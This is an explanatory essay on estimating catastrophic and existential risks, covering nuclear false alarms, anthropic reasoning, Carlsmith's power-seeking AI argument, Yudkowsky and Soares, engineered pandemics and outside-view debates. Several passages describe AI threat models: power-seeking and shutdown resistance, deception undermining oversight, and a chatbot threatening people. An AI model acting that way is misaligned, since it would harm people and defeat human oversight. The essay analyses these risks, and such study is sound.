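Most later scares began with false alarms. In November 1979 a training exercise that simulated a Soviet attack appeared on the live screens of the American warning system, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced reports of incoming missiles. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as five American missile launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve far more missiles. In January 1995 Russian radar operators picked up a Norwegian research rocket, and President Yeltsin's aides activated his nuclear briefcase. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

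The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that such events show how much the world has depended on luck. He found that complicated safety systems fail in ways their designers did not foresee, and that the organisations running them have reasons to play down failures instead of learning from them. The French analyst Bruno Tertrais disagreed in a 2017 article, *On the Brink—Really?*, arguing that procedures and leaders' caution were effective and that most of the famous incidents were further from war than the usual accounts suggest.

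The incidents differ in how much their outcomes depended on luck. In 1979 and 1980, American officers checked the alarms against other radars and satellites and found nothing within minutes, as the system's designers had intended. No one had put Arkhipov on B-59 as a safeguard. Petrov's case is harder to classify. It was his job to judge the alarm, and if he had passed it on, his superiors and the Soviet leadership would still have had to decide to launch, without any confirmation from ground radar. But they would have had only minutes to decide, in one of the tensest years of the Cold War.

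Surviving these incidents cannot settle the dispute. Suppose each of the six had the same chance of leading to war. If that chance was 50%, the world had less than a 2% chance of getting through all six, so we can be fairly sure the chance was lower. If it was 10%, the odds of getting through were 53%, and if it was 1%, they were 94%. The outcome therefore favours 1% over 10% by a factor of less than two. Historians can learn more by reconstructing how many barriers to war remained in each case than by counting incidents, especially as the count depends on what governments have chosen to declassify.

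### The anthropic shadow

Only survivors can examine a record of survival, and some researchers think this makes the past look safer than it was. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that estimating risks from past frequencies systematically underestimates the risk of disasters that leave no observers. The "shadow" is the set of histories that nobody could look back on. Ćirković (2007) had already worked through a simple case in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba or slightly larger.

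Suppose that such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and that it kills everyone 90% of the time. Imagine 200 possible histories. In 100 of them there is no eruption. In the other 100 there is one, and people survive it in only 10. That leaves 110 histories with anyone alive at the end, and in 10 of those, or 9%, the survivors find an eruption in their past. In general, if the disaster has probability P and leaves no observers with probability Q, the share of survivors who find it in their past is

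P(1 − Q)/(1 − PQ)

The numerator is the chance that the disaster happened and people survived, and the denominator is the chance that people survived at all. In the example, the true probability of the disaster is 50%, which is 5.5 times the 9% that survivors would estimate. If the disaster always kills everyone, survivors will find no record of one, whether its probability was 1% or 99%.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had made a similar point about disasters that could sterilise a planet or a whole region of space. They wrote that even though life on Earth has survived for nearly 4 billion years, such disasters might typically strike every 10,000 years and Earth might have been extremely lucky. They got around this problem by using the date Earth formed. If these disasters were frequent, almost all observers would live on planets that formed early,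 but Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. They calculated, with 99.9% confidence, that such disasters strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. That limit does not cover disasters that people cause.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the record never needed this kind of correction. Thomas accepts the 9% but denies that it shows a bias in the estimate. Survivors should expect to find 9% if they already know that the risk is 50%, but real survivors are trying to work out the risk from the record, and their survival is also evidence about it.

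For example, suppose the risk of an eruption is either 50% or 10%, and 90% of eruptions are fatal in either case. Imagine 100 histories under each hypothesis.

| What happens | If the risk is 50% | If the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 50 | 90 |
| Eruption, people survive | 5 | 1 |
| Eruption, everyone dies | 45 | 9 |

Survivors find no eruption in their past in 50 of the 55 histories with survivors (91%) if the risk is high, and in 90 of 91 (99%) if it is low. Taken alone, the clean record therefore favours the low risk by a factor of only 1.09. This weakness is the shadow. But people are alive in 91 histories if the risk is low and in only 55 if it is high, so survival itself favours the low risk by a factor of 1.65. Multiplying the two factors gives 1.8, exactly what we get by ignoring survival and comparing the histories without an eruption, 90 against 50. The evidence from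 survival therefore cancels the shadow.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies Earth's rocks and whose life never depended on what happened here. Nobody would call her biased for taking a long clean record as a sign that eruptions are rare. A person on Earth has the same evidence. This person could not have lived to see a worse record, but Thomas argues that this makes no difference, because our beliefs should depend on the evidence we have, not on evidence we might have had.

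Defenders of the anthropic shadow can answer that nobody should treat their own existence as evidence, since they could never have observed the alternative. Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, tests this argument with a game of Russian roulette. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. The player pulls the trigger, survives, and must play again with either gun. If survival carried no information, it would not matter which gun the player used next. But players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch survive both about once in 1,000 times, because switching guarantees one turn with the dangerous gun. This is a strong argument for treating survival as evidence, at least for anyone who wants to use probabilities to make decisions.

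The dispute over the anthropic shadow is still partly open. Crisford finds that the shadow returns if there are a great many inhabited planets and we compare ourselves only with observers at the same stage of their planet's history. Some observers would then exist at our stage whether the risk was high or low, so our existence would be weak evidence about the risk. Crisford considers the choice of comparison group arbitrary. With broader groups, the effect seems small. In Rose's (2024) *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, a forum thread about Thomas's paper, Lukas Finnveden worked through a two-planet case in which the probability of the more dangerous hypothesis rose from about 36% to 39%. Another participant attributed even this small rise to the doomsday argument, a separate argument that humanity's future is likely to be short. *A Pin and a Balloon* defends the shadow and concludes that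 Earth's climate may have stayed habitable only by luck, so a fairly small human disturbance could tip it into a deadly state.

The ceiling on the rate of natural extinction holds up fairly well even if the worry about survivors is justified. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors assumed that humans need time to become able to date their own fossils, and asked how much this could distort the result. If extinction usually came within 1,000 years, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually fast and would have a short past, whereas ours is long. In their simplest model, the correction raises the ceilings by less than a factor of two, however slowly science tends to develop. The record becomes useless only if science almost never develops in much less than 200,000 years. They find that implausible, partly because some African communities were making art and advanced tools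 more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Thomas thinks even this exception is a mistake, because a long past is evidence of a low extinction rate even if science needed that long to develop.

The dispute makes only a modest difference for the nuclear age, because 81 years without extinction are at best weak evidence about the risk of a war that would kill everyone. If the anthropic shadow is complete, they are no evidence at all. If Thomas is right, they count in full, but they favour a risk of 0.1% a year over 1% a year by a factor of only about two. Over a century, those rates mean a 10% and a 63% chance of extinction, respectively.

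## How arguments for a specific catastrophe work

Because the survival record provides little evidence about new dangers, people usually estimate them by taking the inside view. They describe how a particular technology could destroy civilisation, judge how likely each step is, and combine those judgements into a probability. Critics can then dispute individual steps. But the probability also depends on how the author divides the scenario into steps and whether the scenario leaves something out.

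### The vulnerable world and the friendly world

The most general argument of this kind applies to invention as a whole. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has drawn many white balls (beneficial inventions) and some grey ones (harmful or mixed), but never a black one (a ruinous invention). Bostrom attributes this to luck rather than caution, and adds that people cannot put a ball back.

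Bostrom's main example is the nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Leo Szilard thought of in 1933. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. A government could have closed its physics departments, but scientists abroad would have found the same method. It could have confiscated batteries and glass, but never all of them. Among billions of people, a few hundred would have destroyed a city out of hatred, for ransom or out of curiosity. Nobody could have known before doing the physics that real bombs would be so much harder to make.

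Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from carrying out plots, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and human motives vary so much that some people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Someone could therefore accept the hypothesis and still think extinction unlikely.

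If nuclear bombs were easy to make, individuals could cause mass destruction, but Bostrom describes other kinds of vulnerability. Governments might have strong reasons to use a weapon that only they have. If missile submarines had been easy to track, each superpower could have hoped to destroy the other's arsenal by striking first, and would have feared that its rival would do the same. Billions of small actions could also add up to a disaster, as they would have if the climate were so sensitive that ordinary emissions warmed the planet by 15 or 20°C. Or an experiment that everyone thought safe could destroy the world.

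Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, very effective policing and global governance could prevent the devastation. For the weapons that are easiest to make, this might require constant surveillance of everyone, which could help make a tyranny permanent.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, describes a rival view, the friendly world hypothesis, which holds that humanity is extremely unlikely ever to reach capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance remain as weak as they are now. Nielsen says he implicitly believed this for most of his life. The friendly world hypothesis supports the familiar policy of banning harmful products, such as leaded petrol, while leaving basic research free. If the world is vulnerable, that policy could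 fail, because free research might uncover a simple recipe for mass destruction before anyone knew to forbid it.

The record so far fits the friendly view, but Nielsen uses an imagined planet to show how such a record could mislead. The planet has a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would never have seen one, and their history would suggest that their world was friendly. But burning magnesium is hot enough to pull oxygen out of carbon dioxide. Once the inhabitants learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, one of them could set the whole surface alight.

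*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* objects that the urn treats each draw as independent, whereas real inventions can make later ones safer. A vaccine, for example, reduces the danger from a new way of making viruses. Bostrom accepts that protective technology can close a vulnerability. Since research also produces defences, there is less reason to infer that continuing it must eventually end in disaster. The urn shows how an invention could ruin civilisation, but forecasters have to look at particular dangers to estimate the probability.

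### Ord's estimates

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known set of such probabilities, for existential catastrophe over the following hundred years, in his book *The Precipice* (2020). His *The Precipice Revisited* (February 2024) reviewed how the four best-known risks had changed.

| Danger | Ord's estimate in 2020 | Direction by 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Down |
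| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Up |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Mixed |
| AI with goals that conflict with ours | 1 in 10 | Mixed |

His total for all dangers, including some not in the table, was 1 in 6. He kept the 2020 figures in 2024 because he had rounded most of them to the nearest factor of ten and none had changed by that much.

The climate risk fell partly because countries were emitting less than the worst scenarios assumed. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of the likely warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, which showed that extreme warming had been less likely all along. Nuclear risk rose after Russia invaded Ukraine, and Ord expected arsenals to grow again. For AI, he weighed a dangerous race between large companies against much greater interest from governments. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he gave 2038 as his median date for AI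 that could take over the world if it wanted to, and argued for a moratorium on superintelligence.

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* suggests that even the order of magnitude of such estimates may remain uncertain after a great deal of research. Ben Garfinkel, writing on the EA Forum, gives a reason to be careful about how they rank the risks. When people first hear of a possible threat to human survival, they might reasonably start by giving it a 10% chance of ending badly. Closer study would usually make them less worried, but some dangers are much easier to study than others. Climate scientists can use tested models and records of past temperatures, while people who study AI risk rely on analogies and on today's systems. AI could therefore rank highest partly because nobody has been able to rule out the danger. Garfinkel does not think this makes the worry irrational,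 since better understanding could also show that the danger is greater than it looks.

### Six conditions for an AI disaster

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) explains the reasoning behind an estimate of catastrophic risk unusually explicitly. Its central idea is that power helps with almost any goal, so an AI system that plans well and has the wrong goals might try to gain power over people and stop them from taking it back. This active resistance would distinguish it from a hazard like nuclear contamination, which is also hard to clean up.

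Carlsmith divided the story into six conditions and estimated the probability of each, assuming that all the earlier ones held.

| Condition, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
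| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two estimates of 40% reflect his main doubts. For the third condition, he worried that developers select systems by how they behave, without directly controlling or understanding their goals. But he thought that training strongly against visible power-seeking might solve much of the problem, and that testing might expose many problems before release. For the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of humans losing control. Frightening accidents would probably bring recalls, laws and treaties, much as nuclear accidents led countries to build fewer reactors.

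In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10%. If the first two conditions were certain and the other four probabilities stayed the same, the product would be 9.9%. The second condition has become harder to doubt, because AI companies now compete to sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Someone who also expects the first to hold by 2070, and otherwise agrees with Carlsmith's original estimates, should put the risk at about 10%.

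None of these numbers is very stable. When Carlsmith tried low and high probabilities for the conditions, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also had doubts about the argument as a whole, both because such specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong and because most of the people he discussed it with were already worried about AI.

### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne instead ask what could save humanity and find four main possibilities.

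Scientific barriers might stop AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. This is doubtful because AI can help to improve AI, and because millions of systems no cleverer than people could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and many weapons. Humanity might instead ban the research, but every company and country would be tempted to continue. A serious accident could make a ban more likely, so preventing small accidents may sometimes make a large one more likely.

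If powerful AI does arrive, its goals might keep it from harming us, but Cappelen and his co-authors expect it to come into conflict with us over scarce resources and our attempts to control it. The last way to avoid catastrophe is for people to reliably detect and disable dangerous systems, which is hard to keep up for the few thousand years that the paper considers. If oversight had a 0.1% chance of failing each year, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years.

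Humanity is destroyed only if all four ways of surviving fail. If each has a 50% chance of failing, given that the ones before it have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has an 80% chance, the risk is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Moderate disagreement about each way of surviving therefore produces large disagreement about the risk. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%. Their result is not directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because they cover a much longer period and count a lasting loss of human autonomy as destruction.

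The condition "given that the ones before it have failed" matters because safeguards can fail for the same reason. Suppose each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing on its own, but they all fail together if AI systems become good at deceiving people. The risk is then 50% instead of 6%. Alignment (giving AI the goals its makers intend) and oversight probably do share weaknesses, because an AI system in conflict with humanity would also be harder to supervise.

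Like Carlsmith's calculation, this one multiplies the probabilities of things that must all go wrong. A sceptic can answer Carlsmith by casting doubt on one condition, but Cappelen and his co-authors ask the sceptic to explain which safeguard will work and why.

### Do long chains bias the answer?

Yudkowsky calls one common mistake in such calculations the "multiple stage fallacy". Many people are reluctant to give any single step a probability above 80%. Five steps at 80% give 33%, and ten give 11%, so an author can make almost any outcome look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. When estimating a later step, people also find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have happened. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage while trying to gain power, the world would look very different, and the next step might seem much more likely than it does today.

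Carlsmith discusses both problems. He also admits that disaster could come by a route that skips one of his conditions, and would add a percentage point or two for this. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three conditions, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The check is weak because he was already used to thinking about the original six conditions. Still, the rule for multiplying conditional probabilities is a theorem, so a long chain gives the right answer if its probabilities are right. Short arguments have the opposite weakness, because they can make it easy to overlook how many things have to happen.

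Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, considers Carlsmith's 5% estimate of the risk much too low. He thinks it may be more natural to see many separate routes to disaster than one long chain of events. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* similarly objects that Carlsmith asks how humanity might avoid a catastrophe when he should ask how it could reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely.

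A forecast can reverse depending on whether the forecaster lists the requirements for disaster or for safety. Suppose that safety requires solving alignment, getting every developer to use the solution, preventing misuse and avoiding a war over AI in the meantime. If each has an 80% chance, given success with those before it, the chance of safety is 41% and the chance of disaster is 59%. Someone who tends to assign 80% to each requirement will therefore be optimistic after making a long list for disaster and pessimistic after making one for safety. A forecaster can check for this by doing both calculations. If the probabilities of disaster and safety do not add up to 100%, at least one of the lists needs correcting.

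### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Even a careful list can rest on a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk analysis gives the probability of disaster only on the assumption that the analysis is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

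Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and thinks that if it is flawed, the chance of disaster is also 1 in 1,000. Multiplying the two gives a one in a million risk of disaster from a flawed report. The total risk is therefore about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error.

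A 1 in 1,000 chance that an argument is flawed is an optimistic estimate. One analysis estimated that journals would retract 0.1–1% of medical papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on them.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. His colleagues correctly calculated that it would not. Twelve years later, the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb badly underestimated its blast because they assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in it would add to the explosion. Bostrom remarks that we were lucky the mistake was in this calculation and not the one about the atmosphere.

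Allowing for error in an argument raises very low risk estimates and lowers very high ones, because almost any alternative estimate is less extreme. If a reader is 70% sure that an argument implying a 99% chance of doom is sound, and would otherwise put the risk at 10%, the combined estimate is 0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 10%, or about 72%. A middling estimate such as Carlsmith's could move either way, depending on what the reader would believe without the argument. The outside view can supply that fallback figure. A second, independent argument for the same conclusion makes it more credible, because the chance that both arguments are wrong is lower than the chance that the first one is.

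### The case of Yudkowsky and Soares

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a catastrophe from AI is close to certain. They start from the fact that engineers build modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than by writing its goals line by line. The engineers understand little of what those numbers do, so training may produce goals that led to good performance in training but differ from what the engineers wanted. They compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who like sweet food and sex, and who went on to invent artificial sweeteners and contraception.

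Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with strange goals would threaten people even if it didn't hate them, because it would have uses for the matter and energy they live on and a reason to stop them from switching it off or building a rival. They expect it to win without claiming to know how, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without being able to predict its moves. Engineers also could not learn from their mistakes in the usual way, because nobody would survive the first failure of a system able to kill everyone. Good behaviour in weaker systems is limited evidence of how such a system would behave, since the weaker ones never had a real chance to take over.

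Critics reply that evolution is a poor comparison because it involved no inspection or planning, whereas developers can test a system at every stage and retrain it. Ord adds that language models have plenty of information about human values because they are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, full of moral judgements. He says the challenge now is making them care about those values, which Yudkowsky and Soares also consider the hard part.

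A stronger reply is that people may have many chances to learn before the decisive one. If AI improves gradually, imperfect systems will steal money or seize computers before any system can defeat humanity, and people will respond. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that the last step will still differ from the earlier ones. How much it differs depends largely on how fast AI improves. In the interview with Wiblin, Ord said an explosive rise in ability from AI improving itself was unlikely but credible. If he is right, people will probably have time to learn from failures, but they can't count on it.

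Other critics question whether strange goals would lead an AI system to seek power at all. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to mathematical results that people cite to support the claim that they would. A theorem about most possible goals would not show which goals training produces. An AI system could also have flawed goals without being willing to do whatever it takes to achieve them. Carlsmith suggests that developers might remove a system's tendency to harm people directly even if it still sought power in other ways. Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that training is an unreliable way to instil goals, it doesn't follow that the result will kill everyone. That outcome is nearly certain only if all of these replies fail, though the risk could be serious even if some of them succeed.

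### Evidence from existing AI systems

The behaviour of existing systems is also evidence about these arguments. In 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot that threatened revenge on a journalist for writing a negative story about it and threatened to kill an AI ethics researcher. Ord calls the system badly misaligned, but thinks it was playing a character who makes threats and not really trying to take revenge. The episode fits Carlsmith's worry that a system with serious faults can still look attractive to release. Microsoft did curb the behaviour, which also fits the more hopeful view that developers can learn from early failures.

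Even a more alarming incident might change Carlsmith's total only modestly. For example, an AI system might attack a real target during a security test, although it can explain, when asked, why such an attack would be harmful. Even on an optimistic view, some systems will misbehave before developers fix them, so such an incident might be 90% likely if his third condition holds and 45% likely if it does not. The Bayes factor would then be 2, which raises the probability of the third condition from 40% to 57% and the total from 5% to about 7%. Researchers might also find a kind of training whose good effects carry over to very different situations. If that result is twice as likely when the condition is false, it cancels the increase. Both examples and their numbers are invented, but a single incident or experiment would need a much larger Bayes factor to settle the question.

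### Engineered pandemics

People could start an engineered pandemic deliberately, so this catastrophe doesn't require an AI with goals of its own. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, five people with moderate skills work for a year and produce a disease that kills billions after a single release. He thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years if this became possible. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and the terrorist group al-Qaeda both tried to obtain biological weapons.

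The number of people able to make such a weapon matters as much as the number who want to. Suppose one person in 10 million would release a deadly disease if they could. The chance that at least one person would do so is about 0.01% if 1,000 people have the ability, and 63% if 10 million do. Ord worries that more people will gain this ability by learning from language models how to engineer and spread diseases. Accidents are also a danger, because some scientists make viruses more deadly or contagious to study them, and viruses have escaped from laboratories before.

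These arguments support a high risk of a terrible pandemic better than they support a high risk of extinction. To end humanity, a disease would have to reach isolated communities and kill nearly everyone in them, despite efforts to stop it. Humanity's long survival suggests that the extinction risk from all natural causes combined is probably below 0.1% a century. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is about 30 times that limit. For the risk to be that much higher, engineered diseases would have to be far worse than anything in nature, or people would have to release them much more often than natural ones emerge.

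Defences could also improve faster than weapons. Ord points to machines that could reveal a new disease before anyone has symptoms by reading all the genetic material in a sample of waste water. He also points to air filters and ultraviolet lamps that remove germs from buildings. These defences work against diseases that nobody has seen before, and they give attackers little help. But governments have to pay for them before the disease arrives. Ord was disappointed that Britain and the United States spent so little on preparing for the next pandemic, even after Covid.

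## Which past cases count as similar

A detailed argument about one danger can contain an error that nobody notices, so many forecasters prefer to start from a base rate. They must then decide which past cases resemble the present one. People forecasting the far future have chosen very different cases and reached very different base rates.

### Building projects and homework

The outside view has its best record in construction. In 2004 the engineering firm Ove Arup used Flyvbjerg's data on finished projects to check the budget for a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The planners had estimated basic costs of £255 million and added about a quarter for surprises, for a total of roughly £320 million. Ove Arup found that half of comparable rail projects had exceeded their estimates by 40% or more, and a fifth by 57% or more. An 80% chance of staying within budget therefore required £400 million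 (255 × 1.57). Even a 50% chance required £357 million.

Psychologists have found something similar with smaller tasks. Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010) describes a study of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays 10 days before the deadline and finished one day before it. The students told the researchers that they had finished similar work one day before the deadline in the past, too. In another experiment, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who simply guessed expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before.

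The method suits this case because there were plenty of earlier essays, they were about as similar to the new one as to each other, and the same habits produced all of them. Yudkowsky compares this to drawing one more ball from a barrel after watching many earlier draws. We have no such record for superintelligence, since no civilisation we know of has built it. The dispute is about how well the method works when the past cases are fewer and less alike.

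### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2005

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this in October 2005 on a mailing list run by the Extropians, a group of future-technology enthusiasts. Yudkowsky claimed that no past situation is similar enough to AI to use an outside view to predict when AI will arrive. He thought that the method needs cases that are close to independent draws from the same source and that people usually pick analogies after deciding what the answer should be.

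Hanson replied that much looser comparisons can be useful. He proposed that even events that supposedly have no reference class could be grouped with every other case in which someone predicted an event unlike anything before it. Researchers could count how many of the predicted events happened and how long they took. They could then use regression, a statistical method for separating the effects of several factors, to account for other features of the predictions.

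Yudkowsky objected that Hanson already had a good idea of what he would find when he defined this class. Hanson could equally have chosen predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. Nobody had compiled a list of the predictions in Hanson's class, so a researcher would have to decide which to include and would tend to remember those that fitted the thesis. Kahneman's curriculum team did not have this problem, because its expert already knew what had happened to other teams doing much the same work.

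Researchers could reduce the bias by fixing the rules in advance and having people who don't know the study's purpose collect the cases. The base rate would still depend on which rules were chosen, though. Hanson's class would probably give a low rate, while a class of predictions by leading engineers might give a much higher one.

### Changes in the speed of growth

In 2008 Hanson used a different reference class, in a blog post and in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, made up of the rare occasions when the whole economy switched to a much faster rate of growth. "Singularity" here means a sudden break with earlier trends, which many people expect advanced AI to cause.

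Hanson had estimated the growth rates in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he wrote in 1998 and revised in 2000. In his simplest model, each way of making a living adds its own steadily growing amount to world output:

output at time t = A₁ × 2^(t/T₁) + A₂ × 2^(t/T₂) + …

Each T is a doubling time, and each A sets the initial size of that part of the economy. A new way of living is at first too small to notice. Because its doubling time is shorter, it eventually outgrows everything else, and the whole economy then grows at the new rate.

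| What was growing | Doubling time | When it began to dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE |
| Hunting and gathering | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

The first row shows the size of the largest animal brains, because there was no economy to measure. The model also needs an intermediate stage with a 58-year doubling time, starting around 1730, because the Industrial Revolution began slowly.

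Farming made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it about 60 times faster again. Hanson inferred that a similar jump could come next and that the economy would then double every week to month. Dividing a 15-year doubling time by his own ratios gives a slower result, about three weeks to three months. His shorter times are closer to those from a second model in the 1998 paper, which lets old and new ways of living help or replace each other. In that model, industry's doubling time eventually settles at 6.3 years, and the next one is between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The simpler model fits the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% compared with 1.7%, but its next doubling time could be anywhere from about 18 days to four years.

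The date of the next transition is just as uncertain. Output doubled about nine times under hunting and seven times under farming, and by 2008 it had doubled about ten times under industry. Hanson wrote that the next transition therefore seemed overdue. But brain size doubled 16 times before humans appeared, and if output also doubles 16 times under industry, the next transition would come around 2075.

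He also needed an argument about causes to connect this to AI. Wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries, so a large jump in growth would require something that replaces or greatly improves human labour. Even a revolution in manufacturing would affect too small a part of the economy. He thought machines as capable as people could cause such a jump, especially because their owners could copy them cheaply.

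Hanson was fairly relaxed about the danger. He pointed out that tall people do not fear that short people will murder them in their sleep, because the two groups trade with and marry each other, and that wars mostly happen between separate nations or ethnic groups. He concluded that robots well integrated into the economy would be unlikely to exterminate us. In the blog post he also inferred from past transitions that no single machine built in someone's basement would take over the world. But the transition to farming was bad for many of the people who kept hunting, since farmers soon outnumbered them and took most of their best land. Humanity as a whole survived, but AI could put all of humanity in the hunters' position.

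The historical data are also poor. The long series has only 54 points, and researchers infer output for most of history from rough population estimates. On the rationality forum LessWrong, Holtz doubted that two transitions in human history could establish a pattern. Ege Erdil answered that nobody can simply assume present growth will continue either, so any forecast of the next transition needs some model. Erdil is right, but that doesn't make two cases more informative. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the case for AI rapidly improving itself also rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth.

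### Reference class tennis

A forum user called taw reached a much more sceptical conclusion in *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable* by grouping the singularity with other beliefs that a new world was coming, whether good or evil. People have often held such beliefs, and taw put their success rate at 0%. Anyone who took the outside view, taw argued, should therefore think a singularity very unlikely. The post also classed cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, as one more failed promise of eternal life.

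Even if every past prediction of disaster had failed, that would not show that the probability of disaster is zero, and the class mixes religious prophecies with forecasts based on physics or engineering. Roko, a commenter on the post, suggested that reference classes work because things that look alike often have the same hidden causes. If so, a class is useful only when its members share the causes that matter. A prophet who reads a date in scripture and a chemist who calculates that CFCs will destroy ozone both predict disaster, but for very different reasons.

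Another commenter, Rolf Andreassen, instead grouped cryonics with technologies, such as heart transplants, that let people recover from what used to be irreversible death. He then argued against this grouping because his examples all dealt with the heart, which is basically a pump, whereas cryonics has to preserve the information in a brain.

Yudkowsky complained that taw's rule amounts to saying that nothing ever happens for the first time, which would have ruled out the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Someone replied that he was forgetting all the amazing predictions that failed. A user called Larks gave examples of a simple base rate working well over decades. Fears about coal in the 1890s and food in the 1960s were backed by plausible details, but people who ignored those details and expected another 20 years of ordinary growth would have been right. Yudkowsky accepted these as good examples,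 though possibly cherry-picked, and gave nuclear weapons and the internet as counterexamples, which some people had foreseen by reasoning about details. A growth rate has many separate causes, so one of them can change without changing the rate much. That may be why the outside view works better for growth than for individual inventions.

He also put taw's scepticism into a reference class, beliefs that the future will be just like the past, and gave that class a success rate of zero as well. Yudkowsky calls this "reference class tennis". In his 2010 essay he proposes his own class, which groups self-improving AI with the origin of life and the moment when human design began to replace evolution. If that class is the right one, anyone who expects things to carry on as before will look absurdly cautious. But he doesn't trust this class either. If AI suddenly transforms the world, people will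 say it resembled the origin of life. If the whole economy speeds up, they will say it resembled farming, and if nothing happens, they will say it resembled a failed prophecy. He would rather reason about causes and accept that the resulting predictions are vague.

In the comments, Hanson denied that he had ever tried to end the argument with a single projection. He saw the inside and outside views as two ends of a scale. Outside views use simple categories that people have already found useful in many cases, while inside views depend on longer chains of reasoning about less tested ideas, such as "intelligence" and "self-improvement". He asked for the track record of people who had relied on those ideas. Yudkowsky wanted both sides to set aside their labels, list the bare facts, and ask how much they could learn about the future from each one. He thought they would learn very little about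 AI from the invention of farming.

Both demands are reasonable, and people can meet both at once. Someone who gives up reference classes and reasons about causes instead still has to choose what to include, such as whether to list the conditions for disaster or for safety.

### What people call the outside view

*Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) recommended dropping the phrase "outside view" because people were using it for so many things. Daniel Kokotajlo, who studies the future of AI, had heard people use it for extending a trend, deferring to experts or markets, correcting a suspected bias by intuition, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved an actual reference class. One well-known model of when advanced AI will arrive appears on both his lists, of things people call outside views and things they call inside views.

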